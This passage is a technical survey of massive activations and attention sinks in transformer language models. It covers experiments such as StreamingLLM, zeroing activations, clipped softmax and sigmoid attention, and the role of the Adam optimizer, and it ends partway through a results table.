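# Massive activations and attention sinks: are extreme activations in transformers a functional mechanism?

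## What massive activations and attention sinks are, and what was first found

A massive activation is a single number inside a transformer language model that is about a thousand or more times larger than the typical number around it. An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives much of the model's attention regardless of its meaning. The two tend to occur on the same tokens, and researchers have found them in most of the large language models they have examined. Researchers disagree about what they do. Some think attention requires them because unused attention has to go somewhere. Others think they are a by-product of the optimizer or of where designers place the normalization layers. The dispute matters in practice because very large values make it harder to run models at low numerical precision. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues note in *A Refined Analysis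 of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) that some activations in Google's Gemma 3 models overflow the standard 16-bit number format.

### The parts of a transformer that matter here

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a vector of numbers, called the hidden state or residual stream. In LLaMA2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023, the vector has 4,096 numbers. Each number is called an activation, and its position in the vector is called a dimension. Each layer adds its output to the vector rather than replacing it, so if an early layer adds 2,000 to one dimension, the 2,000 stays until a later layer adds something close to −2,000.

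Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token by itself. The attention block contains a number of heads running in parallel. Every head multiplies a token's state by learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token up to and including itself. This gives one score *s* per token, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

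weight on token *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₜ))

The head's output is a weighted sum of the value vectors. The weights are all positive and sum to one, so a head cannot give every token zero weight.

A block does not read the raw hidden state. It reads a normalized copy, and in LLaMA2 the normalization is RMSNorm, which divides every number in the vector *h* by the vector's root-mean-square size and multiplies it by a learned gain *g*:

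RMSNorm(*h*)ᵢ = *g*ᵢ · *h*ᵢ / √(mean of all *h*ⱼ²)

This layout, called pre-norm, normalizes each block's input but never the residual stream. Values in the stream can therefore grow very large while the blocks' inputs stay moderate. Shangwen Sun, Canziani and colleagues prove in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) that no entry of a normalized vector can exceed the square root of the number of entries before the learned gains are applied. For LLaMA2-7B, that limit is 64.

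### Attention sinks and the sliding window

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) gave attention sinks their name. When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and this cache grows as the text gets longer. Window attention limits the cache by keeping only the most recent tokens. The paper tested this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens, measuring perplexity, or how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 5 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among five equally likely tokens. With the most recent 1,024 tokens in the cache, perplexity was 5,158. When the cache instead held the book's first four tokens and the most recent 1,020, perplexity fell to 5.40.

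The meaning of a book's first four tokens is unlikely to help a model much in predicting the text on page 200. To check this, Xiao and colleagues replaced those tokens with line breaks and got a perplexity of 5.60, so the tokens' position matters here much more than their meaning.

Xiao and colleagues found that beyond the bottom two layers of Llama-2-7B, heads attend heavily to the first token almost everywhere. In their explanation, dropping that token from the cache removes a large part of the softmax denominator. If the token held 90 percent of a head's weight, every remaining weight would become ten times larger, and later layers would receive a mixture unlike any they received in training. They suggest that the first token gets so much weight because a head's attention has to go somewhere even when no token is a good match, and the first token is the one every later token can attend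 to. The word "sink" comes from graph theory, where it means a node that takes in flow and passes none on, according to MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*.

The StreamingLLM method consists only of keeping the sinks permanently in the cache. It held perplexity steady over texts of 4 million tokens and ran up to 22.2 times faster per token than the working alternative, recomputing the window for each new token. It does not lengthen the model's memory, since the model can't use tokens that have left the cache.

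Dropping the first tokens did much more damage in some models than in others. In Llama-2-7B, perplexity was 3,360 without them and 9.59 with four initial tokens kept. The corresponding figures were 460 and 15.0 in MPT-7B, and 17.9 and 12.1 in Falcon-7B. Xiao and colleagues recommend keeping four tokens, but in their results one was enough for Falcon, MPT and Pythia, and only Llama-2 needed more. They attribute the need for several to training data without a consistent first token. To test this, they trained small models of 160 million parameters, one of them with a learned placeholder token at the start of every sample. That model needed only the placeholder to reach a perplexity of 18.01, while the ordinary one needed two initial tokens to reach 18.05. The gain is slight, but the model with the placeholder came to rely much more heavily on its sink. When all initial tokens were withheld,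 its perplexity rose to 1,235, compared with 27.87 for the ordinary model.

Later work has found sinks in many other models. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, define a sink as a token that gets an exceptional share of attention while carrying little information. They report that in LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token receives the most attention in 98 percent of heads. In BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, the sinks are separator tokens, and in image models they are patches of blank background. Researchers often compare models by their sink ratio, the share of heads whose average attention to the first token exceeds a threshold, usually 0.3.

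### Massive activations

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Mingjie Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few activations in the hidden states of these sink tokens were far larger than the rest. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the four largest had magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2. They used a deliberately loose definition, calling an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median of its hidden state. By that definition, a short sentence in LLaMA2-7B has at most four massive activations out of about 40,000. The largest activations reached 7,100 in Mixtral-8x7B, where the median was 0.3, and exceeded 15,000 in LLaMA2-70B.

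Massive activations appear in regular locations. In LLaMA2-7B, they appear abruptly in the output of layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32, and then fade. They are always in dimensions 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first period or line break. In LLaMA2-13B, they appear at layer 4 in dimensions 2100 and 4743, on the first token only. Some other models, including Mixtral, also have them on commas and on words with little content, such as "and" or "of". Which token comes first barely matters. Shangwen Sun and colleagues later tested every token in seven models' vocabularies in first position, and between 98.4 and 99.9 percent of them produced massive activations.

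Massive activations are easy to confuse with outlier features, which Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) had already described in *LLM.int8()* while trying to store models at 8-bit precision. Outlier features are dimensions where magnitudes reach 6 or more in at least a quarter of the layers and at least 6 percent of token positions; in large models they affect about 75 percent of positions. An outlier feature is a dimension with large values across many tokens, while a massive activation is a single, far larger value on one token. Mingjie Sun and colleagues applied a version of the 2022 criterion to LLaMA2-7B and 13B and found 10 and 25 outlier features, none in a dimension that held massive activations. Kaul and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, saw both patterns in GPT2-Medium and concluded that the outliers found across all tokens are unrelated to attention to the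 first token and need a separate remedy.

### Setting the values to zero, and to their means

Mingjie Sun and colleagues tested whether massive activations affect the model's output by setting them to zero at the layer where they first appear, then letting the rest of the computation run as normal. LLaMA2-7B's perplexity on WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles, rose from 5.47 to infinity. Its average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 68.95 to 36.75 percent, which is no better than guessing. LLaMA2-13B's perplexity rose from 4.88 to 5,729, and its accuracy fell from 71.94 to 37.50 percent. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations had no effect.

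Mingjie Sun and colleagues then replaced each massive activation with its average over 100 other texts. Perplexity in the 7B model stayed at 5.47, and accuracy changed by a hundredth of a percentage point, to 68.94 percent. Massive activations vary little relative to their size. The largest has a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141, while an activation of median size has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3. So the model depends on these values being present, but they carry almost no information about the text. The researchers compare them to bias terms, the constants that an ordinary linear layer adds to its output.

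A very large constant in the residual stream shrinks the other entries when the next block normalizes the state. Suppose a 4,096-dimensional state holds 2,622 and −1,547, and the other 4,094 entries are around 0.2 in size. The squares sum to about 9.27 million, almost all of it from the two large entries, so the root-mean-square is 47.6. Normalization (leaving out the gains) divides every entry by this value, which brings the large entries to about 55 and −32 and the rest to about 0.004 in size. In an ordinary token, where all entries are around 0.2 in size, the same operation brings them to around 1.

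A second token might have 802 and −477 in the same two dimensions and entirely different small entries. Dividing by its root-mean-square, 14.6, turns the large entries into 55 and −33. Normalization nearly erases whatever information the small entries held about either token, so the next block receives nearly the same vector for a first word as for a period. In LLaMA2-7B, Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that once the large values appear, the cosine similarity between tokens that carry them is close to 1.

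The arithmetic also suggests why zeroing the two large entries is so disruptive. The root-mean-square drops from 47.6 to 0.2, so each of the other 4,094 entries reaches the next block about 240 times larger than it would have been.

### From large values to attention

Since keys and values are computed from the normalized state, tokens with massive activations have nearly the same key and value vectors in every text. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that, from layer 3 of LLaMA2-7B on, attention scores before softmax tend to be negative between ordinary tokens but slightly positive against the keys of tokens with massive activations. Softmax exponentiates the difference, so these tokens receive most of the attention weight.

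They then split each head's output in two. Write C for the set of tokens with massive activations, *p*ᵢ for the weight on token *i* and *v*ᵢ for its value vector:

output = (sum of *p*ᵢ*v*ᵢ over tokens in C) + (sum of *p*ᵢ*v*ᵢ over all other tokens)

For the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", C contains "Summer" and the first period. The part of the attention output that comes from C was nearly identical for every attending token, and within a layer it was also similar across prompts. Each token therefore receives a fixed vector plus what the head gathers from the rest of the text.

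Mingjie Sun and colleagues tried supplying this constant directly. They trained a GPT-2, a small and much-studied model from OpenAI, with an extra learned key and value in every attention head, both independent of the input. After 50,000 steps on about 2 billion tokens, the model had no massive activations and matched an ordinary GPT-2 on held-out text. Both scored 3.04, a figure labeled perplexity in the paper, though it looks like the training loss. Most of the attention went to the extra key, even in the first layer.

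Three weaker versions left the massive activations in place: prepending a learned sink token, as in StreamingLLM; fixing the extra key and value at zero, which amounts to adding 1 to the softmax denominator; and adding a constant vector to the head's output without any extra key. The bias interpretation alone doesn't easily explain the last failure, because if the model lacked only a constant in its output, adding one should have been enough. It seems to matter that the weight a head gives the constant can vary from token to token.

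The pattern extends to some image models. In CLIP, which matches images with captions, zeroing the two largest activations cut accuracy substantially, but setting them to their means did not. In a version of the image model DINOv2 trained with "registers", extra learned tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image, the massive activations moved into one register. Fixing all registers at their average values left the largest model's accuracy unchanged at 87.0 percent. Two sizes of another image model, MAE, had no massive activations.

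### The same tests on more models

The overwriting experiments on language models covered two models from one family, and the bias experiment covered one small model from another family. Owen and colleagues repeated both on more models. They found massive activations in 17 of the 18 pretrained language models they examined, the exception being OLMo-2-7B. The table gives WikiText perplexity for some of those 17, with the usual start-of-text token included.

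| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

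Setting the values to their means did no harm in any of the seventeen models. Setting them to zero destroyed the performance of six models, badly damaged three, and left eight within about 11 percent of their original WikiText score. Owen and colleagues found no clear rule that separates these groups, but models tended to collapse if their values shot up in the first layers, stayed flat, and dropped at the end. The test itself may explain this pattern, because it zeroes the values only once, where they first appear. In OPT or Falcon-2-11B, the values build up over many layers, so later layers may restore them. If so, a good score after zeroing does not prove that the model could do without them.

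The evidence that an explicit bias replaces massive activations came from GPT-2, but the table shows that zeroing them barely affects that model's performance. The evidence that models depend on them came from LLaMA2. When Owen and colleagues trained their own models with the extra keys and values that serve as biases, GPT-2's massive activations again lost most of their magnitude, though the model scored lower on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, throughout training. The biases did not reduce massive activations in a LLaMA-style model of one billion parameters. Its largest activation was 1,416 without the biases and 1,512 with them, and average accuracy fell from 50.3 to 49.6 percent. Attention went to the extra slot in layers 3 to 6 and then returned to the start-of-text token.

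Other changes to the same model did reduce its massive activations. Replacing RMSNorm with Dynamic Tanh, which squashes each number separately, lowered the maximum activation to 47, with accuracy at 49.9 percent. Rescaling the weights during training to hold their variance at a target lowered the maximum to 235 and raised accuracy to 52.5 percent, although 235 still counts as massive beside a median of 0.2. Combining the two changes gave a maximum of 45 and the same accuracy as the unmodified model, 50.3 percent. In every variant, attention still concentrated on a few tokens.

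Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) repeated the zeroing test most recently, in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*. Hybrid models use ordinary attention in only some layers. The others use a variant that needs less computation and has a fixed-size memory. In the hybrids they studied, the large values peak just before each ordinary attention layer. When they zeroed the first token's four largest entries at each of those points in six models, average accuracy over ten tasks fell from 51.6 to 29.4 percent. The relative loss ranged from 21.9 to 63.6 percent across models. Accuracy fell most on finding a fact in a long text and least on everyday physical reasoning.

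They intervened before every ordinary attention layer, which gave later layers less chance to restore the values. In follow-up tests they also held the normalization denominator at its original size, so that normalization could not inflate the remaining entries, and the losses were still substantial. Replacing the large entries with the channel's mean hurt retrieval too. This is consistent with the 2024 result, because the channel's mean removes the spike, whereas Mingjie Sun and colleagues used the average of the massive values themselves, which kept them massive.

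### Three separate questions

Overwriting these values can show whether a particular trained model depends on them. So far, LLaMA2, Mistral and the hybrids have been found to depend on them, while several other models apparently do not.

Testing whether training needs massive activations requires models trained without them. A network can come to depend on an activation simply because it was present while the rest of the network was learning. The GPT-2 model with explicit biases and the LLaMA-style model with Dynamic Tanh are early examples of models trained without massive activations, and both are small.

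Neither kind of experiment explains why the activations are so large. A token with values of 100 and −59 among entries of 0.2 would also normalize to about 55 and −32, with the rest near 0.11, so increasing the 100 to 2,622 does little to the next block's input except make the other entries smaller. The large values develop during training. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues (2025) tracked the Pythia models across training checkpoints and found that the values follow a curve regular enough for a five-parameter formula to fit.

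## The functional account: heads need somewhere to put unused attention

Many attention heads are useful only some of the time. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai et al., 2024) describes a head in Llama 2-7B whose attention ranges widely over GitHub code but concentrates on the first token in Wikipedia text. On the functional account, concentrating on the first token is how a softmax head switches off. The head can't give every token zero weight, but it can give almost all its weight to one whose value vector is tiny. Its output is then close to zero and leaves the hidden state almost unchanged, which researchers call a no-op.

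### The price of a no-op

Suppose a head compares a token with 100 keys. The sink's key has score *s* and the other 99 have score 0. Since exp(0) is 1, the sink's weight is exp(*s*) / (exp(*s*) + 99). The sink gets 99 percent of the attention when exp(*s*) is 99 × 99 = 9,801, so *s* is about 9.2. With 4,095 other keys, the same score would give the sink only 71 percent, and 99 percent would take a score of about 12.9. The other tokens would get exactly zero only if the gap between the scores were infinite. Transformers usually divide the dot product of query and key by the square root of the head's dimension before softmax, so in a 64-dimensional head a score of 9.2 requires a dot product of about 74.

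Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, argue that this leads to very large activations in four steps:

1. A head with nothing to add gives most of its weight to a few common tokens that carry little information, such as punctuation, and learns small value vectors for them.
2. Concentrating the weight this way requires a wide range of scores.
3. The head computes its scores from a normalized state, and normalization shrinks large entries. The feed-forward block in the layer before must therefore output very large values if a wide range is to survive.
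4. Softmax never gives a token exactly zero weight, so the gradient always favors pushing the scores further apart, and the outliers keep growing as training continues.

The push in the last step weakens but never stops. If a token has weight *p*, a small increase in its score raises the weight by *p*(1 − *p*) times that increase. This factor is 0.0099 at a weight of 99 percent and 0.001 at 99.9 percent.

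Guo and colleagues worked out how fast the score grows in a toy task. Each character is drawn at random, with probabilities that depend on the character before it. The exception is that after a trigger ("t", "e" or a space), the next character copies the one just before the trigger. In a one-layer transformer trained on this task, the attention head does the copying. Disabling the head ruins the model's predictions of the copied characters but leaves its other predictions intact. At characters that are not triggers, the head attends to the start token, which has the smallest value vector in the sequence.

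For a simplified version of this model, Guo and colleagues prove that when the start token's value vector is small and constant, its score grows like half the logarithm of training time, so each extra point of score multiplies the training time needed by about 7.4. They also prove that a high score drives the value vector toward a small constant. This supports the fourth step for scores, but the simplified model has no normalization, so the proof gives little evidence about activations in the thousands. In their experiments, unusually large hidden states appeared on the start token only in models with three or more layers, even though the one-layer model had a clear sink.

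### Letting the weights reach zero

The observations behind the four steps came mainly from BERT. Bondarenko and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and counted any activation more than six standard deviations from the mean as an outlier. In the two late layers they examined, more than 97 percent of the outliers fell on separator tokens, periods and commas. The dimension with the most outliers corresponded to a head that put nearly all its attention on those tokens, whose value vectors were small. In an image model, the outliers similarly fell on uninformative patches such as background.

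To test whether the outliers exist to produce near-zero weights, they changed softmax so that it could produce exact zeros. Their clipped softmax stretches each weight *p* and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

clipped weight = clip((ζ − γ) · *p* + γ, 0, 1)

With ζ = 1 and γ = −0.03, this is 1.03*p* − 0.03, so every weight below about 2.9 percent becomes zero. A head can then output nothing by spreading its attention evenly over 100 tokens, since each would have a weight of 1 percent. A clipped weight also passes back no gradient, which removes the pressure described in the fourth step.

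In BERT models trained from scratch with this change, the largest activation was 20, compared with 735 in ordinary models. Perplexity improved slightly, from 4.49 to 4.41. After conversion to 8-bit numbers, perplexity rose to 1,294 in the ordinary models but only to 4.55 in the clipped ones. Stretching the attention weights only at the upper end, which lets them reach exactly 1 but not exactly 0, left the largest activation at 741. With γ = −0.003, which zeroes only weights below 0.3 percent, the largest activation was 688.

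The same change worked badly in OPT-125M, a small model that, like the models in the previous section, generates text from left to right. The largest activation fell from 340 to 63, but perplexity rose from 15.84 to 16.29. Kurtosis, a measure of how heavy-tailed the activations are, rose from 1,778 to 19,728. Bondarenko and colleagues had no explanation for this.

Results in OPT were better with a gate, a learned factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output and can therefore shrink it directly. The gate lowered OPT-125M's largest activation to 8.7 and its perplexity to 15.55. In a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the largest activation fell from 428 to 67, while perplexity rose slightly, from 12.13 to 12.21. Two quite different ways of making a no-op easier therefore both reduced extreme values, which is good evidence that the no-op is connected to them.

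### When sinks appear in training

If sinks are a way of switching heads off, they should appear only after heads have learned something worth switching off. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tracked when sinks appeared in LLaMA-style models with about 60 million parameters, excluding word embeddings. The standard model trained for 20,000 steps on 5 billion tokens. Sinks emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then became more common, reaching a sink ratio of 18.18 percent by the end of training. Similarly, in Guo and colleagues' toy task, attention to the start token began to rise as the model learned to copy.

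The amount of training data also mattered. Models trained repeatedly on the same 50 or 100 million tokens for the full 20,000 steps had sinks in fewer than 1 percent of heads. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data rather than to overfitting, although the two explanations are hard to separate because those models began to overfit within the first 2,000 steps.

The results for learning rate fit the functional account less well. When Gu and colleagues lowered the learning rate from 0.0008 to 0.0001 and lengthened training in proportion, from 10,000 to 80,000 steps, the sink ratio fell from 23.44 to 6.29 percent, while the validation loss improved from 3.79 to 3.67. Weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero during training, raised the sink ratio from 15.20 percent with no decay to 41.08 percent at a setting of 0.5, while the loss worsened slightly from 3.72 to 3.80. Much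 stronger decay spoiled training, and the sinks disappeared. Sinks may well serve a purpose, but how many heads have a sink depends heavily on the training settings.

Where attention sinks form depends on the training data. When Gu and colleagues put the same fixed token second in every training sequence, 69 percent of heads had their sink there and none had it on the first token. A sink seems able to form on any early token that is easy to recognize.

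### A key without a value

Mingjie Sun and colleagues proposed that sink tokens supply a constant the model needs in its attention output. Gu and colleagues separated that constant from the attention it receives by adding different learned parameters to every head of their small model.

| Added to each head | Sink ratio, added key | Sink ratio, first token | Validation loss | Massive activations |
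|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 18.18% | 3.73 | Yes |
| Learned key and value | 72.76% | 0.04% | 3.72 | No |
| Learned key, value fixed at zero | 73.34% | 0.00% | 3.72 | No |
| Learned value only | – | 17.53% | 3.73 | Yes |

When a model was given an extra key with a zero value, which can absorb attention but adds nothing to the output, that key completely took over as the attention sink. The model performed as well as the others. Adding a constant to the output without a key changed almost nothing. Heads also used the added key about four times as often as they had used the first token, which suggests that many more heads will switch off when they have an easy way to do so.

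Gu and colleagues then fixed the added value vector at nonzero lengths. The added key's sink ratio was 70.03 percent at length 1, 44.43 percent at length 5, and 1.51 percent at length 20. At length 20, the sink was back on the first token in 25.88 percent of heads. Massive activations also returned, and the loss hardly changed. If the sink's function were to supply a constant, it is not obvious why a larger constant would shift attention away from the added key.

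This seems to conflict with an experiment by Mingjie Sun and colleagues, in which adding a key and value both fixed at zero did not remove GPT-2's massive activations. The key probably explains the difference. A zero key always scores 0, while a learned key's score depends on the query, so a head can attend to it strongly at one token and weakly at the next. The two experiments also used different kinds of model. LLaMA2 trained with the constant its sinks supply and may still rely on it, but Gu and colleagues' models did equally well without one.

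The result is less certain to hold in larger models. Owen and colleagues added learned keys and values to a LLaMA-style model with one billion parameters, and its massive activations remained.

### Removing the competition between tokens

Bondarenko and colleagues concluded from the clipping tests that exact zeros were what mattered. Gu and colleagues found that a head doesn't need exact zeros if its weights don't have to sum to one. They replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score separately into a number between 0 and 1, and did not divide the results by their total. A sigmoid never reaches zero either, but it can make all the weights small at once. The sink ratio in the small model fell to 0.44 percent (computed as if the weights summed to one), and the loss was 3.70. When they kept the sigmoid but divided by the total, the ratio rose to 30.24 percent.

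Normalization alone doesn't always produce sinks. One variant that allowed negative weights had no sinks either with normalization or without it, though the loss was worse, at 3.85 and 3.91. The combination of positive weights and a fixed total seems to cause sinks.

At one billion parameters, replacing softmax with sigmoid attention without normalization reduced the sink ratio from 45.11 to 2.46 percent, and the model had no massive activations. Its loss was 3.10, compared with 3.07 for softmax, so its perplexity was about 3 percent higher. Sinks may be slightly useful at that size, or the training settings may just have suited softmax better.

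### A task that requires a sink

These experiments show what training tends to produce. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that for one task, every accurate softmax model must have a sink, however it was trained.

Each input in the task begins with a start token that carries no content. The other tokens contain numbers drawn independently from a continuous distribution with bounded density, and one of these tokens, at a random position, is marked as the trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens after the start token, up to and including the trigger. At every other position it must output zero. Ran-Milo measures error as the worst case over all inputs and positions.

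The main theorem covers models with one attention layer and one head. For any small ε and δ, there is an error level η such that every softmax model with error at most η gives the start token a weight of at least 1 − ε at all non-trigger positions, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the head gives substantial weight to an ordinary token at a position where the output must be zero. Then the value matrix must map that token to nearly zero. But the head uses the same value matrix at the trigger, where the token's content has to appear in the average, so the average would be wrong. Only the start token can have a value of zero without causing this error.

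Guo and colleagues' simplified model also has solutions without a strong sink, in which the start token's value vector cancels the contribution of the other tokens. Because that vector is fixed, it can do this only when the contribution is always the same. Random content changes with every input, so it prevents this cancellation.

Ran-Milo also constructs a model with ReLU attention that solves the task perfectly with no weight on the start token. ReLU attention sets negative scores to zero and does not force the weights to sum to one. The impossibility proof extends beyond softmax to any attention whose weights always sum to at least some positive constant and in which adding a token never raises the weight on another. Penalizing attention to the first token would therefore tend to move the sink elsewhere or make the no-op less accurate.

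The theorem is much weaker for models with several layers, where it guarantees a sink in at least one layer, at one or more non-trigger positions. In a trained four-layer model, some heads had strong sinks and at least one had none. The models in the proofs also lack feed-forward blocks, normalization and residual connections. Ran-Milo's multi-layer experiments did include residual connections, and used sequences of 16 tokens. The paper does not claim that sinks are unavoidable in every architecture. The theorem also does not establish how often heads need such an accurate no-op when processing ordinary language, though heads like the one in Llama 2-7B suggest that something similar is common.

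### Limiting how much tokens mix

The no-op argument is about one head at one position. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) consider the effect of attention across a whole network. Many layers of averaging information across tokens can make the tokens' states too similar to be useful, and can spread a small change in one token to all the others.

Barbero and colleagues derive a bound on how strongly one token's final state can depend on another token's initial state. The bound adds up all the routes that information can take through the layers, and each route's contribution depends on the product of the attention weights along it. A sink draws weight away from these routes. For a route through three layers, a weight of 0.1 in each layer gives a product of 0.001, and if a sink reduces each weight to 0.01, the product falls to one millionth.

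"Why do LLMs attend to the first token?" tests whether the sink limits mixing between tokens by changing one token in a Gemma 7B prompt and measuring how far the effect spreads. It spread more when the first token was removed. One head in the same model responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token, so doing nothing and limiting mixing can be two descriptions of the same behavior. However, removing the first token puts the model in a situation that was rare in training, and Xiao and colleagues had already shown how badly that can disrupt attention. The result shows that a trained model uses its sink to limit mixing, but a model trained without a sink might limit it in some other way.

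This account also implies that sinks should be stronger where there is more mixing to limit. Barbero and colleagues found almost no sinks in models trained on texts of 128 tokens, and more in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with a sink at a strict threshold of 0.8 rose from 45.97 percent in the 8-billion-parameter model to 73.49 percent at 70 billion and 78.29 percent at 405 billion. The evidence on size is mixed, because Gu and colleagues, using the usual threshold of 0.3, saw a clear increase with size only in the Pythia family.

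### From sinks to very large values

Softmax heads could need sinks without needing massive activations. Gu and colleagues' models with an added key had sinks but no massive activations. Shangwen Sun and colleagues report that either can be suppressed on its own without harming language modeling.

The best argument that massive activations are themselves functional is that they turn an ordinary token into a suitable sink. A sink needs a key that attracts attention and a value vector that adds little to the head's output. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key in LLaMA3-8B is shorter than average, and that it gets high attention scores because it points in nearly the same direction as the queries. A few dominant entries in the token's hidden state can fix that direction, since they make the normalized state almost the same in every text.

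*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (ICML 2026) proposes that sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between ordinary tokens and the sink. In its experiments, suppressing massive activations weakened the sinks, but removing the sink token's value vector restored them. This agrees with Gu and colleagues' results, in which massive activations were absent when the added slot had a value of zero and returned when its value was large.

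None of this requires activations in the thousands, as the earlier normalization example showed. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen and Yao, 2026) suggests that the extra size comes from training. The gradient on a token's value vector is a sum of gradients from all later tokens, each multiplied by the attention that token paid to it. A sink therefore collects gradient from the whole text. This gradient shrinks as it passes back through RMSNorm, roughly in proportion to the size of the hidden state, so doubling the state roughly halves the gradient. Very large activations could therefore limit the sink token's gradient, even when further growth barely changes the model's output.

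To test this, Chen and Yao trained models of about 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters with a change called V-scale, which multiplies each value vector by *r* / (*r* + *C*), where *r* is the vector's squared length and *C* is a learned constant. Long vectors pass through almost unchanged, while short ones, such as those of sink tokens, shrink and pass back much less gradient. As Chen and Yao expected, the models still had sinks but their massive activations were weaker. However, V-scale also shrinks the sink's value vector in the forward pass. If massive activations exist to keep that vector harmless, V-scale would make them less necessary, so the result fits both explanations.

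## The artifact accounts: the Adam optimizer and the placement of normalization

Even if attention heads need a sink, that does not explain why a sink token has an activation of 2,622 in a single dimension instead of moderate values spread over many. Two explanations, either of which could be true without the other, trace the extreme values to ordinary design choices. Kaul and colleagues attribute them to Adam, the standard optimizer, which scales each parameter's update separately. Shangwen Sun and colleagues attribute them to the pre-norm layout, which lets the residual stream grow without limit.

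### Why no dimension should stand out

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) starts from the observation that rotating the residual stream need not change what a transformer computes. Every block reads the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. If the whole stream were rotated and those matrices adjusted to match, the model would compute the same function with different numbers in every dimension. Apart from small effects of normalization, the architecture gives no dimension a special role, so a large vector should point in a random direction. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector of length 2,622 would typically have entries of magnitude about 41.

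The 200-million-parameter model they examined concentrated large values in particular dimensions. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of its 1,280 dimensions reached magnitudes above 6, and kurtosis was far above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Replacing the normalization's separate gains with a single shared gain did not prevent this. Rotating the matrices of a trained model barely changed its loss, so rounding error was an unlikely cause. They also trained a model in which every block read and wrote through its own fixed random rotation. It matched the ordinary model's loss, and the kurtosis of its residual stream was almost exactly 3. A transformer can evidently learn just as well without concentrating large values in particular dimensions.

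Adam was the main suspect left. It keeps two running averages for each parameter, *m* for the gradient and *v* for the squared gradient, and changes the parameter by

−(learning rate) · *m* / (√*v* + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant. Suppose the gradient on two parameters is steadily (0.6, 0.8). Plain gradient descent (SGD) moves the parameters in that proportion. Adam divides each gradient by its own typical size, so it moves both by the same amount. With the axes rotated, the same slope could be (1, 0), and Adam would move only the first parameter. Adam's path depends on the choice of axes, while SGD's does not.

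This shows that Adam can treat dimensions as special, but not why it would make a few of them huge. Elhage and colleagues wrote that they could not "claim to have conclusively put the blame on Adam". Caples and Neuhaus followed up in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* by training the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with momentum SGD. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Caples and Neuhaus still list Adam's exact mechanism as an open question.

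### Rotating the gradient

Kaul and colleagues wanted an optimizer that learns as fast as Adam without favoring the model's own axes. Their OrthoAdam draws a random rotation matrix *Q* for each parameter tensor before training and keeps it fixed. Each update then has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient *g* as usual.
2. Rotate it to get *Qg*.
3. Update Adam's running averages with the rotated gradient, and compute Adam's step from them.
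4. Rotate the step back with *Q*ᵀ and apply it to the parameters.

The model itself does not change. Only Adam's bookkeeping happens along different axes.

They combined OrthoAdam with softmax-1, a modified softmax with an extra 1 in the denominator:

weight on token *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (1 + exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*ₜ))

Softmax-1 lets a head output nearly zero by making all its scores very negative, as does the fixed zero key and value that Mingjie Sun and colleagues tried. In a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters, the first token received the most attention in 53 percent of cases with ordinary softmax and in 2 percent with softmax-1.

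The table shows the separate effect of each change in models that all used a single normalization gain. The values for kurtosis and largest activation are averages over layers. For scale, a GPT-2 hidden state with one enormous value among its 768 dimensions would have a kurtosis of nearly 768.

| Model (130M) | Change | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | Largest activation, first token | Perplexity |
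|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Neither | 515 | 142 | 7,018 | 22.9 |
| GPT-2 | Softmax-1 | 175 | 144 | 1,134 | 22.7 |
| GPT-2 | OrthoAdam | 446 | 20 | 4,285 | 23.1 |
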